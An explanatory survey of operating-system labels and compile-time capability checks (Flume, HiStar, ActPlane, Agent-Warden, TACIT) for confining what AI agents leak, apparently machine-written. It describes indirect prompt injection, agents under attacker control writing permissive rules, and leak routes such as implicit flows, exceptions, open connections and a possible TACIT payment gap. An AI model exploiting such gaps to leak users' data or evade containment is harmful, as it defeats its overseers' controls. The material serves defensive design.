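# Operating-system labels and language-level checks for confining the data flows of AI agents

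## Why permissions alone do not stop an agent leaking data

Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that deals with where data may go after a program has read it. It developed in the 1970s, largely through work for the United States military, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The concern was that a program might read a secret file and copy it into a file that less trusted people could open. AI agents raise a similar concern because a single agent can often both read a user's private files and send messages.

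*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a user by calling tools in a loop. Tools are functions that connect the model to files, websites and other programs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it picks the requested action out of that text, runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next. The tool boundary is the point where this software hands a request to a tool.

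The loop also lets strangers write to the model. A web page that the agent fetches joins the same stream of text as the user's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such a page, hoping the model will follow them. Developers have tried to train models to ignore planted text, but persistent attackers have kept getting through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from security researchers at Google, several universities and elsewhere, therefore treats the model the way an operating system treats any process, as something that may try anything. On this view, the surrounding system has to stop a bad action whether it starts with an attacker, a mistake or the model's own objectives.

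### Reading is allowed, posting is allowed

Suppose a user gives an agent this task:

1. Read a confidential contract.
2. Read a public web page.
3. Run a software project's test script.
4. Write a summary of the contract to a private file.
5. Post a notice, based only on the web page, to a public channel.

The usual safeguard is access control, which decides who may read or change what. The agent needs permission to read the contract and to post to the channel, and both permissions are reasonable. The harm would come from a sentence of the contract appearing in the notice, but neither permission depends on what the notice contains. An administrator who follows the principle of least privilege can remove every permission the task does not need, and those that remain are still enough for the leak. Removing either of these two would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do the task.

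Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, criticised the systems of her day for controlling each immediate access to an object while ignoring the paths that a collection of access rights opens up. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, argue that to keep a file confidential by access control alone, its owner must grant access only to programs that will not pass the contents on. Those programs already obey an information-flow rule, but access control cannot identify them. A firewall does not close the gap, because any useful firewall lets some traffic through without checking whether it reveals a secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out the same limit in a sandbox, the isolated environment in which many agents now run. The sandbox controls whether the agent can access the data, but not what the agent does with it afterwards.

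One could split the job between two agents, giving one the contract and the private file and the other the web page and the channel. That would work quite well for this task, as long as nothing else connects the two agents. The split is a crude information-flow policy that lets nothing pass between compartments. It fails when the user wants something that needs data from both, such as a private memo comparing the contract with the terms on the web page. Somebody then has to decide how to classify the memo.

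### Labels and the join

A label is a mark on data, or on whatever holds the data, that records how secret or how trustworthy the data is. Denning built her model from a set of labels (she called them security classes), a relation between them and an operation for combining them. The relation, written A → B, means that information with label A may flow into a place with label B. With two secrecy labels, public and confidential, information may flow from public to confidential but not from confidential to public.

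Labels need not stand in a single line. Denning's example is a system with medical, financial and criminal records, in which a label is a set of these categories and data may flow only to places whose label includes all of its categories. Medical data cannot flow to a place marked {financial}, nor financial data to one marked {medical}. A report that uses both takes the label {medical, financial}. That is their join, which Denning writes A ⊕ B, and it has two defining properties:

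- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B: each input may flow to the place where the combined result goes.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C: a place fit to receive each input separately is also fit to receive the combination.

The second property keeps the join from being stricter than necessary. Without it, a system could give every mixed result the system's highest label, which would be safe but nearly useless. A value computed from several inputs may flow to a destination b only if the join of all the input labels may flow to b's label. Denning also requires the relation to be transitive, because if a program may copy a to b and then b to c, banning a direct copy from a to c achieves nothing.

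Secrecy concerns where data may end up, while trustworthiness concerns where it came from. Kenneth Biba worked out this difference in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). One of his examples is a library routine that everybody should be able to run but hardly anybody should be able to alter. No single secrecy level gives both results, so each item needs one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. Data made from several inputs is as secret as the most secret input and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy one.

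In the example task, let the contract be confidential and trusted, and the web page public and untrusted. The memo comparing them gets

(confidential, trusted) ⊕ (public, untrusted) = (confidential, untrusted).

Text that combines private data with a stranger's words may go into the private file but not to the public channel. Because part of it came from a stranger, a careful system would also not let it determine which command the agent runs next. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu's 1993 tutorial, explains why it is sound to combine the secrecy labels and the trust labels separately. If any two labels in each ordering have a least upper bound, so do any two pairs of labels.

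If the web page is the only input to the notice in step 5, the notice is (public, untrusted), and a channel that accepts public text from any source can take it. But the agent had already read the contract when it wrote the notice. Sandhu's cautious rule is that if nobody knows what a program does inside, we should assume that everything it has read may flow into everything it writes. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) had already described the drawback of this approach. Mechanisms that ignore a program's structure are easy to build, but they apply the restrictions on every input to every output, even when an output depends on only some of the inputs. The caution is hard to dismiss for a language model, because the model processes all its input together and nobody can yet trace with confidence which part shaped which sentence. The layers differ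 mainly in how they count the notice's inputs.

The rules for moving data between labels are older than Denning's algebra. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a mathematical model of a secure computer for MITRE, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. In later work that built on it, a program could read data only at or below its own secrecy level and modify data only at or above it, so information could move only to the same or a higher level. Denning's 1976 paper generalised these rules, treating military levels as one possible ordering. Biba's report, dated 1977, applied the military model to trustworthiness instead of secrecy.

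### What it means for nothing to leak

The goal of labels is usually stated as noninterference, which means that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it in terms of the commands that users give a machine. One group of users does not interfere with a second if removing the first group's commands from any sequence never changes what the second group sees. Sabelfeld and Myers use a version better suited to programs, which compares two runs that differ only in their confidential input.

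The test for the agent is to do the task twice with the same web page and two different contracts. The private summaries should differ, but the notices and anything else an outsider can observe should be the same. (Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a fair comparison has to hold the random choices fixed or compare the probability of each output.) This test is much stricter than a search for copied sentences. Suppose the agent leaves out the notice's last line whenever the contract contains a penalty clause. The notice contains no text from the contract, but a reader who knows the rule still learns something about the contract. Denning called this an implicit flow, in which information passes through a program's choices rather than through copying. The guarantee also depends on what the outsider can see. A system that controls the notice's text may still leak information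 through the time it posts the notice.

Software can check for forbidden data flows before a program runs, which is called static checking, or while it runs. Denning and Denning showed how a compiler could do static checking. For each statement, it combines the security labels of the sources into one label, called their join, and it rejects the program if any result could flow somewhere that label forbids. The check adds nothing to the running time and covers paths that a particular run would never take. It also rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose only forbidden copy depends on two contradictory conditions and so can never happen. No compiler can accept every harmless program and reject every harmful one, because such an exact test would also solve the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no general method can do.

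Run-time checking attaches labels to the actual data and tests each movement. It doesn't need the program text in advance, but it covers only one run, and noninterference is a property of all possible runs. Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate this with a program that sets a public variable to 0 and then changes it to 1 if a secret number is odd. When the number is even, the change never happens, so the monitor has nothing to check, but anyone who knows the program and reads the 0 can tell that the number is even.

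The choice between operating-system labels and language-level checks matters more for agents. Christodorescu and colleagues write that an agent that picks each tool call after seeing the last result has "no fixed program to analyze". Static checking is possible only if the model first writes its plan as code, as in CaMeL, one of the agent designs they discuss.

### Capabilities, exceptions and what everybody has to trust

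Languages that check agent code often rely on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable value or token that gives its holder the right to use some resource. The idea is usually traced to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers that run many programs at once. If a function receives the contract's text but no capability for the network, the file system or the channel, it can summarise the contract and return the summary, but it cannot send the text anywhere. Capabilities are still a form of access control, and Sabelfeld and Myers class them that way, because code that holds both the contract and the right to post can post the contract. Capabilities begin to help control data flows when a system can prove which ones a piece of code can reach.

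Strict noninterference also blocks some disclosures that most people want to allow. If the user decides to announce the date the contract was signed, a secret input has to affect a public output. Declassification is the deliberate removal or weakening of a secrecy label, and a declassifier is the trusted component with the right to do it. Endorsement is the equivalent for trustworthiness and marks untrusted data as trusted. As early as 1974, Bell's *Secure Computer Systems* exempted some trustworthy programs from the rule against writing downward, provided someone had first shown that they would not leak. Goguen and Meseguer thought blanket exemptions needlessly dangerous and wanted a precise policy for what each exempt program might do. Their objection also applies to agents, because a declassifier that grants every request from the model offers little protection.

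The declassifier belongs to the trusted base, which is all the code, hardware and people that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes in this base the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy, the component that enforces the policy, the labels, and the machinery that carries labels from one piece of data to the next. It leaves out the model and most tools. Many existing agents instead include the model, relying on it to refuse bad requests. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this weak because if a guard blocks 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker will look for the other 1%. The specification for the enforcing component dates from the 1970s, and MITRE restates it as three conditions: the component must see every access, it must be impossible to tamper with, and it must be possible to prove correct. Even a perfect component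 enforces only the policy it has, and a user's loosely worded request may not translate into the right policy.

### Three places to put the check

The three main proposals check data flows in different places. In the first, the operating system labels processes, files and connections, and it can enforce the check because every process must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection. In the second, the agent writes its actions in a language whose compiler rejects unsafe code before any of it runs. In the third, the software around the model labels individual values as the agent works and compares those labels with a policy at each tool call.

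A check can detect different things at each of these places. At the operating system, it can detect the test script in step 3 opening its own connection, but it cannot identify a "notice" or a "summary". A check at the tool boundary can work with those categories, but in step 3 it receives only a request to run a script. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that checks placed only at the final tool call can leave gaps. They also describe the opposite problem in agents that operate a web browser, where a policy written in terms of clicks and keystrokes means very little, and note that one project, ceLLMate, moved its checks to the messages between browser and website. MITRE stated the general rule in 1977 that enforcement has to be as fine-grained as the policy. For example, a mechanism that can only allow or deny access to a whole file cannot protect just one part of it.

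## The case for labels on processes and files

The test script in step 3 of the example task may start an installer, which may open a network connection. Neither action crosses the tool boundary, but both go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process (a running program) has to ask the kernel to open any file or connection it needs, and this request is called a system call.

The main reason for putting labels in the operating system is that a check in the kernel applies equally to a shell script, a Python program and a compiled program from an unknown vendor, without anyone having to rewrite them. According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, ordinary programs can escape such a check only by breaking into the kernel or by running outside the monitored environment. Checks in a programming language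 apply only inside the program. *Laminar*, which describes a research system combining both kinds of check, notes that language-level checks alone guarantee nothing about files or about sockets, the channels through which programs communicate.

*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) describes the many ways a virus scanner could leak data, since it has to read all of a user's private files and start many helper programs. On Linux, a scanner under an attacker's control could send the files over its own connection or get the mail program to send them. It could also take over another running process, or leave the files in a shared temporary directory for the scanner's update program to collect. An administrator could try to ban the system calls involved, but such a list is easy to get wrong, and a mistake either leaks data or breaks the scanner.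 Zeldovich and colleagues wanted to state where the data may go and have the kernel enforce that on every route. An agent with command-line access is in much the same position as the scanner, except that planted text may also change its behaviour halfway through a task.

Linux has features for confining programs. Seccomp limits the system calls a process may make, while AppArmor and Landlock limit the files and other resources it may use. *ContractWarden* (2026) proposes kernel-enforced limits that a person approves for each agent. It points out that the existing features cannot automatically restrict a program's network access once it has read a particular file, or carry that restriction along when the data passes through a second file.

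### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

*Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) traces the idea of adjusting labels as data moves back to the ADEPT-50, a late-1960s system. In the military systems that followed, a security administrator defined a fixed set of categories, and application programmers could not add their own. A fixed set does not work for a website with thousands of users whose data must stay separate. Asbestos, a research operating system, let any process create a new category, called a compartment, and gave that process the right to declassify data in it.

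Asbestos gives each process two labels. The send label records how restricted the data that has reached the process is, and the receive label sets the most restricted data it may accept. A process P may send a message to a process Q only if

P_S ⊑ Q_R,

where P_S is P's send label, Q_R is Q's receive label, and ⊑ has the same meaning as Denning's arrow. When the message arrives, the kernel replaces Q's send label with the join of the two send labels, Q_S ⊔ P_S. Each label assigns every compartment a level from 0 to 3, or a special level, ⋆, which stands for the right to declassify. Suppose a process that has read Bob's files has level 3 in Bob's compartment. By default, other processes accept only level 2, so Alice's terminal cannot receive anything from this process unless somebody with rights over Bob's compartment raises the terminal's limit.

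HiStar kept most of this scheme but made programs responsible for their own labels. A thread, one strand of execution within a process, must raise its own label before it can read more restricted data. A second label, called its clearance, limits how far it can raise the first. In the virus-scanner example, the update program's clearance is too low for it to read Bob's files directly. The scanner's label stops it from writing to anything the update program can read, so it can't pass Bob's data to that program through the temporary directory. HiStar's trusted base is small, since the kernel has about 15,200 lines of C code and almost everything else runs without special trust. But HiStar is a separate operating system, so it does not automatically get Linux's new hardware support and other improvements.

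*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) presented Flume, which brought labels on processes and files to the existing operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. Flume's monitor is an ordinary program. On Linux, a small kernel module stops confined processes from making most system calls directly, and the monitor carries out the permitted ones for them. Flume adds about 21,500 lines to the trusted base, which also includes the whole Linux kernel. *Trusted Reference Monitors for Linux using Intel SGX Enclaves* (Bell-Thomas, 2020) contrasts this design with the later CamFlow, which put the monitor inside the kernel.

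### Flume's rules applied to the contract

Flume marks data with tags, which are tokens with no built-in meaning. A label is a set of tags, and the join of two secrecy labels is simply their union. For each process p, Flume keeps the following sets:

- S_p, the secrecy label, contains a tag for each kind of private data that may have reached p.
- I_p, the integrity label, contains a tag only if somebody has endorsed every input to p for that tag.
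- O_p, the ownership set, contains p's capabilities. For a tag t, the capability t+ is the right to add t to p's labels, and t− is the right to remove it.
- D_p contains the tags for which p holds both capabilities.

The tag c stands for the contract. The user's login program creates c, gives c+ to every process and keeps c− for itself. Krohn and colleagues call this export protection. Any process can accept the tag and read the contract, but only the login program, or a program it trusts with c−, can release the contract's contents.

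The first rule covers changes of label. A process may replace a label L with a new label L′ only if it owns the plus capability for every tag it adds and the minus capability for every tag it removes:

{L′ − L}+ ∪ {L − L′}− ⊆ O_p.

The agent starts with an empty secrecy label. It can add c to the label because every process has c+, but it cannot remove c without c−.

The second rule covers messages. A message from p to q is safe if and only if

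S_p − D_p ⊆ S_q ∪ D_q and I_q − D_q ⊆ I_p ∪ D_p.

The first half deals with secrecy. If p has a secrecy tag that it cannot both add and remove, then q must either have that tag too or be able to add and remove it. With the D terms, privileged processes don't have to change their labels before and after each message. Flume treats a file as a process whose labels never change, so reading a file counts as a message from the file to the reader. It treats the network and everything else outside its control as a process with empty labels.

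Suppose the agent has added c to its label and read the contract. It does not have c−, so D_p is empty. The private file for the summary has the secrecy label {c}. Writing the summary passes the secrecy check, because

{c} − {} ⊆ {c} ∪ {}.

Posting to the public channel means sending a message to the network, whose secrecy label is empty. The check becomes

{c} − {} ⊆ {} ∪ {},

which is false, so Flume refuses. It refuses even if the notice draws only on the web page, because the label belongs to the whole process. If the login program posts the same text, D_p is {c}, the left-hand side becomes {c} − {c} = {}, and the message may go out. The login program has then declassified it.

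The second half of the rule works in the opposite direction. Suppose a settings file determines which commands the agent may run, and only processes with the integrity tag v, for "vetted", may change it. A process with the label {v} cannot read the web page, because {v} is not contained in the network's empty integrity label. If Flume lets every process give up v, this one can drop the tag and read the page, but it can no longer write to the settings file.

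In Flume, a process with an open network connection cannot take on a secrecy tag unless it also has the right to remove that tag. Otherwise it could read the contract and send it over the connection. This rule would be awkward for many of today's agents, because their model runs on another company's server and the program that runs the agent's loop has to send the contract's text over the network to get a summary. Under Flume, that program would need c−, which would make it part of the trusted base, or it would have to pass the text to a small trusted program that communicates only with the model's provider.

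File names cause a similar problem. A process that has read the contract cannot create a new file in an ordinary public directory, because the file's name, or even its existence, could reveal something about the contract. The process has to create an empty file with the right label first, then raise its own label and read the contract. Flume also offers special directories for files that a process creates after raising its label.

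### Labels that rise by themselves

Asbestos uses floating labels, which the kernel raises whenever a process receives more restricted data. In HiStar and Flume, the process must request the change first. Krohn and Tromer explain in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System* how floating labels can leak secrets. Whether a process's label rises depends on whether it has been sent a secret, and the label then determines which other processes it can still reach. Cooperating programs can therefore pass on a secret through the pattern of which processes stop sending messages. Krohn and Tromer estimate that Asbestos could leak kilobits per second this way, because it creates processes so quickly.

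A Flume process must accept a secrecy tag before it can receive data carrying that tag, and it then loses the ability to write to processes without the tag. Because the process decides before it receives the data, the content of the secret cannot affect the decision. Krohn and Tromer proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume, meaning that in the model, unprivileged processes with a secrecy tag cannot affect processes without it. The proof covers Flume's rules but not errors in its code, or signals that programs can send each other through the processor, memory and disk.

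In Flume, however, a process must request changes to its own label, which suits agents poorly because an agent often discovers what it needs to read only after reading something else. The user's shell can set a program's label when it starts the program, as it does in one of Krohn and colleagues' examples for an untrusted text editor that was not written to handle labels. But an agent that starts the example task with the tag c is blocked from posting anything from the beginning, and one that starts without c has to request it at the right time. With floating labels, an unmodified agent can read whatever its permissions allow, and the kernel adjusts the label as it goes. For most agents that convenience is probably worth the extra channel. Programs must deliberately work together to leak data through that channel, and the more common danger is an agent that simply sends the data.

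### How ActPlane follows data through the kernel

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, apply floating labels to agents on ordinary Linux. Their system uses eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into the kernel and running them at chosen points, such as just before a file opens. An ActPlane policy starts with source declarations. Each one names a program, a file or a network address and attaches a label to whatever matches. Rules then specify an operation, the labels that make the rule apply, what the system should do, and an explanation for the agent. A rule for the contract might look roughly like this:

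```
source CONTRACT = file "/work/contract.txt"

rule keep-contract-private:
  block connect endpoint "*" if CONTRACT
  because "This process may hold text from the contract."
```

The labels spread through five kinds of system operation:

- **fork**, which creates a new process from an existing one, gives the child its parent's labels.
- **exec**, which replaces the program that a process is running, leaves the process's labels in place.
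- **read** adds a file's labels to the process that reads it.
- **write** adds a process's labels to the file it writes.
- **connect** carries labels between a process and a network address.

ActPlane stores the labels on each process, file or address as 64 bits, one for each possible label. If the rightmost bit stands for AGENT and the next for CONTRACT, an agent that has read nothing has the value 01. When it reads the contract, whose value is 10, the kernel computes the join of the two values in a single machine operation, bitwise OR, which sets every bit that is set in either input. The result is 11. The format allows only 64 different labels, whereas HiStar's 61-bit category names are practically inexhaustible. Sixty-four labels should be enough for one agent's task, but would not be enough for a website with a category for every user.

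Suppose the agent reads the contract and then runs the test script. The shell that starts the script inherits the CONTRACT label from the agent, and so does every program that the script starts. If one of them tries to connect to an outside server, the check blocks the attempt before the kernel opens the connection. If the script copies the contract into a temporary file, the file gets the label too, and so does any program that later reads it. The check doesn't depend on how the agent worded its tool call. It also works after the agent's software has cut or summarised the earlier conversation, because the kernel still holds the label. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, checks on tool calls missed many violations inside scripts, and ActPlane detected them.

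A rule can have one of three effects. With "notify", the operation goes ahead and the agent receives a message. With "block", the kernel refuses the system call before it takes effect, and the agent can try something else. With "kill", the system ends the process after the operation. Zheng and colleagues suggest "kill" for an agent that may be under an attacker's control, because it stops the process from trying other routes. For secrecy, "block" is safer. Killing a process just after it starts the version-control program Git can still prevent it from committing changes, but killing it after it has written the contract to a public file does not undo the write.

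Some rules depend on the order of events. One of Zheng and colleagues' example rules forbids a commit unless the project's tests have passed since the last change to the code. ActPlane enforces this with a time gate, which opens when the test command succeeds (exit code 0) and closes when a program changes a source file. If the gate didn't close again, one successful test run would permit every later commit. Another kind of gate checks whether a process descends from a particular program, which can keep a sub-agent within its own directory.

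When a rule blocks an action, ActPlane passes the rule's explanation to the agent so that it can correct its mistake. Flume, by contrast, silently drops forbidden messages between processes, because an error could reveal something about the receiver's label. The designs differ because Krohn and colleagues were concerned about programs that cooperate to leak data, while Zheng and colleagues also want to help an agent that is trying to follow its instructions. Zheng and colleagues' threat model excludes side channels, the contents of files and attacks on the kernel.

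ActPlane also appears weaker than Flume on connections that are already open. Its published rule language covers connecting to an address and receiving data from it, but not sending data over an existing connection. If an agent connects to a server before reading the contract, the rule above does not apply when the agent sends the text. Flume avoids this by refusing the label change while the connection is open.

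### Who writes the rules

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* notes that a kernel check has no access to the user's original request or the agent's reasoning, so it recommends kernel checks as a backup to checks in the agent's own software. Zheng and colleagues address this limitation in ActPlane by putting more knowledge into the rules. For example, to write a rule that requires running the tests before committing, the writer has to know which command runs the project's tests. The agent has usually read the project's files and can work this out, so ActPlane lets it write rules itself.

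The danger is that an agent under an attacker's influence will write rules that permit everything. ActPlane deals with this through nested policy domains. Each domain covers a process and the processes it starts, and a child domain D has all its parent's rules as well as its own:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D).

An agent can add restrictions for itself or a sub-agent, but it cannot remove or weaken a rule it inherited. A checker in the kernel examines every proposed change for direct and indirect attempts to do so. For example, if an inherited rule makes an exception under a certain condition, the agent cannot invent a label that satisfies that condition.

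How much a rule can be trusted depends on when it was loaded. Rules loaded before the agent starts have higher authority, whether a person or another AI system wrote them. They apply even if an attacker fully controls the agent, as long as the kernel is sound. Rules the agent adds while it runs only help a well-meaning agent avoid mistakes. In the worst case the agent adds none, and the rules loaded before it started still apply.

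This division is sensible, but the rules with the strongest guarantees are written with the least information about the task. In one set of tests, Zheng and colleagues had a separate AI agent write the protective rules in advance. That agent received only the task description, so text planted in a file or web page could not influence it, but it also could not check which files held sensitive data. The agent doing the task gets this information later, when its rules no longer protect against an attacker.

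Zheng and colleagues are also somewhat optimistic about the size of the trusted base. They include the kernel engine and the higher-authority rules but leave out the compiler that translates rules into the form the kernel uses, because, they argue, its bugs could weaken only the agent's own rules. But the compiler also translates the higher-authority rules before the agent starts, so a bug could weaken a protective rule, and the kernel would enforce the weakened version.

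### Agent-Warden and the mark that returns to the parent

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use similar tracking to record what an agent has influenced. (*AgentLoupe* (2026) also keeps labels in the kernel to observe agents.) Instead of many labels, Agent-Warden uses a single mark, which shows that a process or file has some connection with the agent. The mark starts on the agent's own process and spreads according to four rules:

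1. A new process inherits the mark from its parent and keeps it if it switches to another program.
2. When a marked process successfully writes to a file, the file receives the mark. Renaming the file does not remove it.
3. When an unmarked process successfully reads a marked file, the process receives the mark.
4. When a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark.

The fourth rule is deliberately broad, so the parent receives the mark even if it never uses anything the child produced. Cui and colleagues accept such false connections because agents often start processes that last only a few milliseconds, and a record that lost track of them would have gaps that an attacker might exploit.

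In Cui and colleagues' main test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and then had it renamed. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, used the small program `cat` to read the renamed file. The researchers compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse, a tool that records events reported by an agent's own software. Langfuse had no record of what happened after the file left that software. Agent-Warden marked `cat` when `cat` read the file, then passed the mark to the monitoring script when `cat` ended. It reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions, on each of two processor types. The researchers designed the chain themselves, so the result confirms that the four rules work as intended, but it does not show how many unplanned routes they would cover.

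Agent-Warden does not yet follow pipes, which programs commonly use to send output to one another. The exit rule partly makes up for this, because a child that pipes its output to its parent still passes on the mark when it ends. But the rule can also mark the wrong process. If the original parent has already ended, Linux assigns the child a new parent, sometimes the service manager that starts many of the machine's background programs. The service manager would then receive the mark when the child ends, and under the first rule, so would every program it starts afterwards.

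Such errors are tolerable in Agent-Warden because it only monitors, so a false mark wastes some of an investigator's time but does not interrupt anybody's work. A system that blocked actions based on the same mark could stop unrelated programs from running properly. Cui and colleagues leave blocking to future work, along with tracking through pipes, network connections and files that programs access directly in memory.

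## The case for capture checking of agent-written code

An operating system that labels whole processes refuses the notice in step 5 because the process posting it has also read the contract. A compiler works on the program's text, so it can check where each piece of data goes and could allow the notice without releasing the contract. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types), which works this way. TACIT uses Scala, a programming language designed by Martin Odersky. The agent writes a short Scala program that uses its tools, instead of calling them one at a time, and the compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs.

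Odersky and colleagues propose to "make the medium safe", whereas most work on agent safety tries to make the model trustworthy through training, monitoring or human approval. In their threat model, they treat the agent's model as a possible attacker. They also distrust the agent's own software, every program the agent submits, and everything the agent reads from outside. They trust the compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes checked programs and, optionally, a separate local model that may process secret text.

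TACIT relies on types, which tell a compiler what each value is and how a program may use it, so it has the usual advantages of static checking. A full formal specification of the agent's behaviour would guarantee more, but few people could write one for an everyday task. The approach also avoids Christodorescu and colleagues' objection that an agent has no fixed program to analyse. The agent can still decide its next step after seeing the last result, but each step is a complete program that the compiler can check.

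### What a capture set records

In Scala, a capability is an ordinary variable. A function that saves a summary might look like this:

```
def save(fs: FileSystem^, text: String): Unit =
  val out = fs.access("summary.txt")
  out.write(text)
```

The variable `fs` gives code the right to use files, and the caret marks it for the compiler to track. Code without access to such a variable cannot open a file.

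Tracking is harder with closures, which are functions that can use variables from the code around them. Suppose the program defines `log` as `(s: String) => out.write(s)`. Another part of the program can then write to the file by calling `log`, without mentioning `out`. In most languages, the type of `log` would show only that it takes text and returns nothing. Capture checking gives it the type `String ->{out} Unit`. The part in braces is the capture set, which lists every capability the function might use, including any that a particular run doesn't use.

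Scala's function types then differ in what they allow a function to capture:

- `A -> B` is a pure function, which captures no capabilities.
- `A ->{out} B` may capture `out` and nothing else.
- `A => B` may capture anything.

A function can be used where the program requires a certain type only if its capture set is a subset of the set that type allows. The set {out} is not a subset of the empty set, so a closure that writes to a file cannot be used where a pure function is required. Wrapping `log` in a second function doesn't change this, because the second function captures `log`, and the compiler traces `log` back to `out`.

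Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) explain in *System Capybara* why capture checking adds little to ordinary code. The standard `map` function on lists, which applies a function to every item, keeps its old signature and still accepts functions with side effects. The compiler also infers most capture sets, which helps because models have seen few examples of this experimental feature. Odersky and colleagues chose Scala because they consider it the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities at compile time. Haskell can mark pure functions but has no built-in capabilities, and the older capability language E checks capabilities only while the program runs.

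### Two programs the compiler rejects

Under TACIT, the administrator lists the paths that hold secret files. Reading one of these files returns a `Classified[String]`, a wrapper around the text, instead of a plain `String`. The agent can work on the text through the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only a pure function and puts the result in a new wrapper.

The following program tries to post the contract to the public channel:

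```
1  requestNetwork(Set("channel.example")) {
2    requestFileSystem("/work") {
3      val contract = readClassified("/work/contract.txt")
4      contract.map { text =>
5        httpPost("https://channel.example/post", text)
6      }
7    }
8  }
```

Line 1 requests a capability to contact one host, and line 2 requests one for the files under `/work`. Each lasts until its block ends. The program doesn't name them, because Scala passes them automatically to functions that need them. Line 3 is legitimate and gives `contract` the type `Classified[String]`. Line 4 passes `map` a closure in which `text` stands for the contract's actual words.

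Line 5 doesn't compile. `httpPost` needs the network capability from line 1, so the closure captures it. If we call that capability `net`, the closure has the type `String ->{net} String`, but `map` requires a function with an empty capture set. Because the compiler checks the program before running it, even line 3 never executes. The agent can't avoid the error by requesting a new network capability inside the closure, because `requestNetwork` needs a capability too.

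Agents wrote similar programs in Odersky and colleagues' tests. One would have printed a secret key for GitHub from inside `map`, and another would have written secret recommendations to a file. In both cases the compiler reported that a capability "cannot flow into capture set {}".

The wrapper also blocks Denning's implicit flows. Suppose the agent writes code to omit the notice's last line if the contract contains a penalty clause. The code can search the contract inside `map`, but the result is a `Classified[Boolean]`, which an `if` statement outside the wrapper can't use. The notice is a plain string based on the public web page, so the same program is allowed to post it.

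A different kind of program tries to keep a permission after it should have ended. This version names the file capability to make it easier to follow:

```
1  val readLater = requestFileSystem("/work") { fs =>
2    () => fs.access("/work/budget.txt").read()
3  }
4  readLater()
```

Line 1 requests the capability and stores the block's result in `readLater`. Line 2 returns a function of type `() ->{fs} String` that would read the file only when called. The permission ends with the block on line 3, so line 4 would use the file system without permission.

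The compiler rejects this code because the function's type mentions `fs`, which does not exist outside the block, so `readLater` has no valid type there. If line 2 read the file immediately, the block would return a plain string, which captures nothing, and the compiler would accept it. In one of Odersky and colleagues' recorded runs, an agent made this mistake less obviously by returning a list of file handles that each still captured the file system.

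### What the language has to guarantee

These checks work only if the language meets three requirements:

- Capability safety means that code cannot forge a capability or hide its use of one.
- Capability completeness means that every effect relevant to safety requires a capability, except for effects that the system contains at run time.
- Local purity means that a type can limit a piece of code to certain capabilities, or to none.

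Without local purity, capabilities would be only a form of access control.

Capture checking depends on library writers to require a capability for every function that can send data. If they miss one, the compiler will treat a closure that calls it as pure. Odersky and colleagues may have left such a gap when they adapted TACIT to AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks. In their banking interface, `sendMoney` lists no capability. The interface also lets agents query a model inside `map`, and the agent is warned in its instructions that side effects there happen immediately. So a closure could apparently send a payment with secret text in its subject line.

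Capability safety comes mostly from Scala's safe mode, a restricted version of the language for untrusted code. Full Scala lets programmers override the type checker. For example, a programmer could cast the file-writing closure `log` to a pure type, and the compiler would stop tracking its access to the file. According to Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation, safe mode removes unchecked casts and pattern matches, a module of unsafe features, annotations that switch off checks, and reflection, which lets a program look up and call code by name as it runs. It also makes capture checking compulsory, including for changes to data in memory, and allows access to global objects only if they are safe themselves.

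Library authors can exempt a module from these rules with the annotation `@assumeSafe`. One of Scala's examples is a mail function that asks the user for confirmation before sending anything. The mail program underneath may be unsafe, but the agent can reach it only through the confirmation step. The compiler doesn't verify that an exempt module is safe, so each one becomes part of the trusted base.

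### Exceptions and kinds of capability

Safe mode does not stop code from throwing exceptions, which interrupt a program when something goes wrong and can leak information. A closure inside `map` could throw an exception whenever the contract contains a penalty clause, and code outside could detect whether it was thrown. Tracking every exception in types would be impractical because many ordinary events, such as dividing by zero or running out of memory, can cause one.

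TACIT therefore catches exceptions at run time, using Scala's `Try` class to turn them into ordinary values that it can put in a `Classified` wrapper. The compiler also prevents exceptions from carrying capabilities. The AgentDojo version also hides the error message, so a failed closure looks successful to the agent while the user gets an empty result. The agent's instructions are to return an explanatory text instead of throwing an exception.

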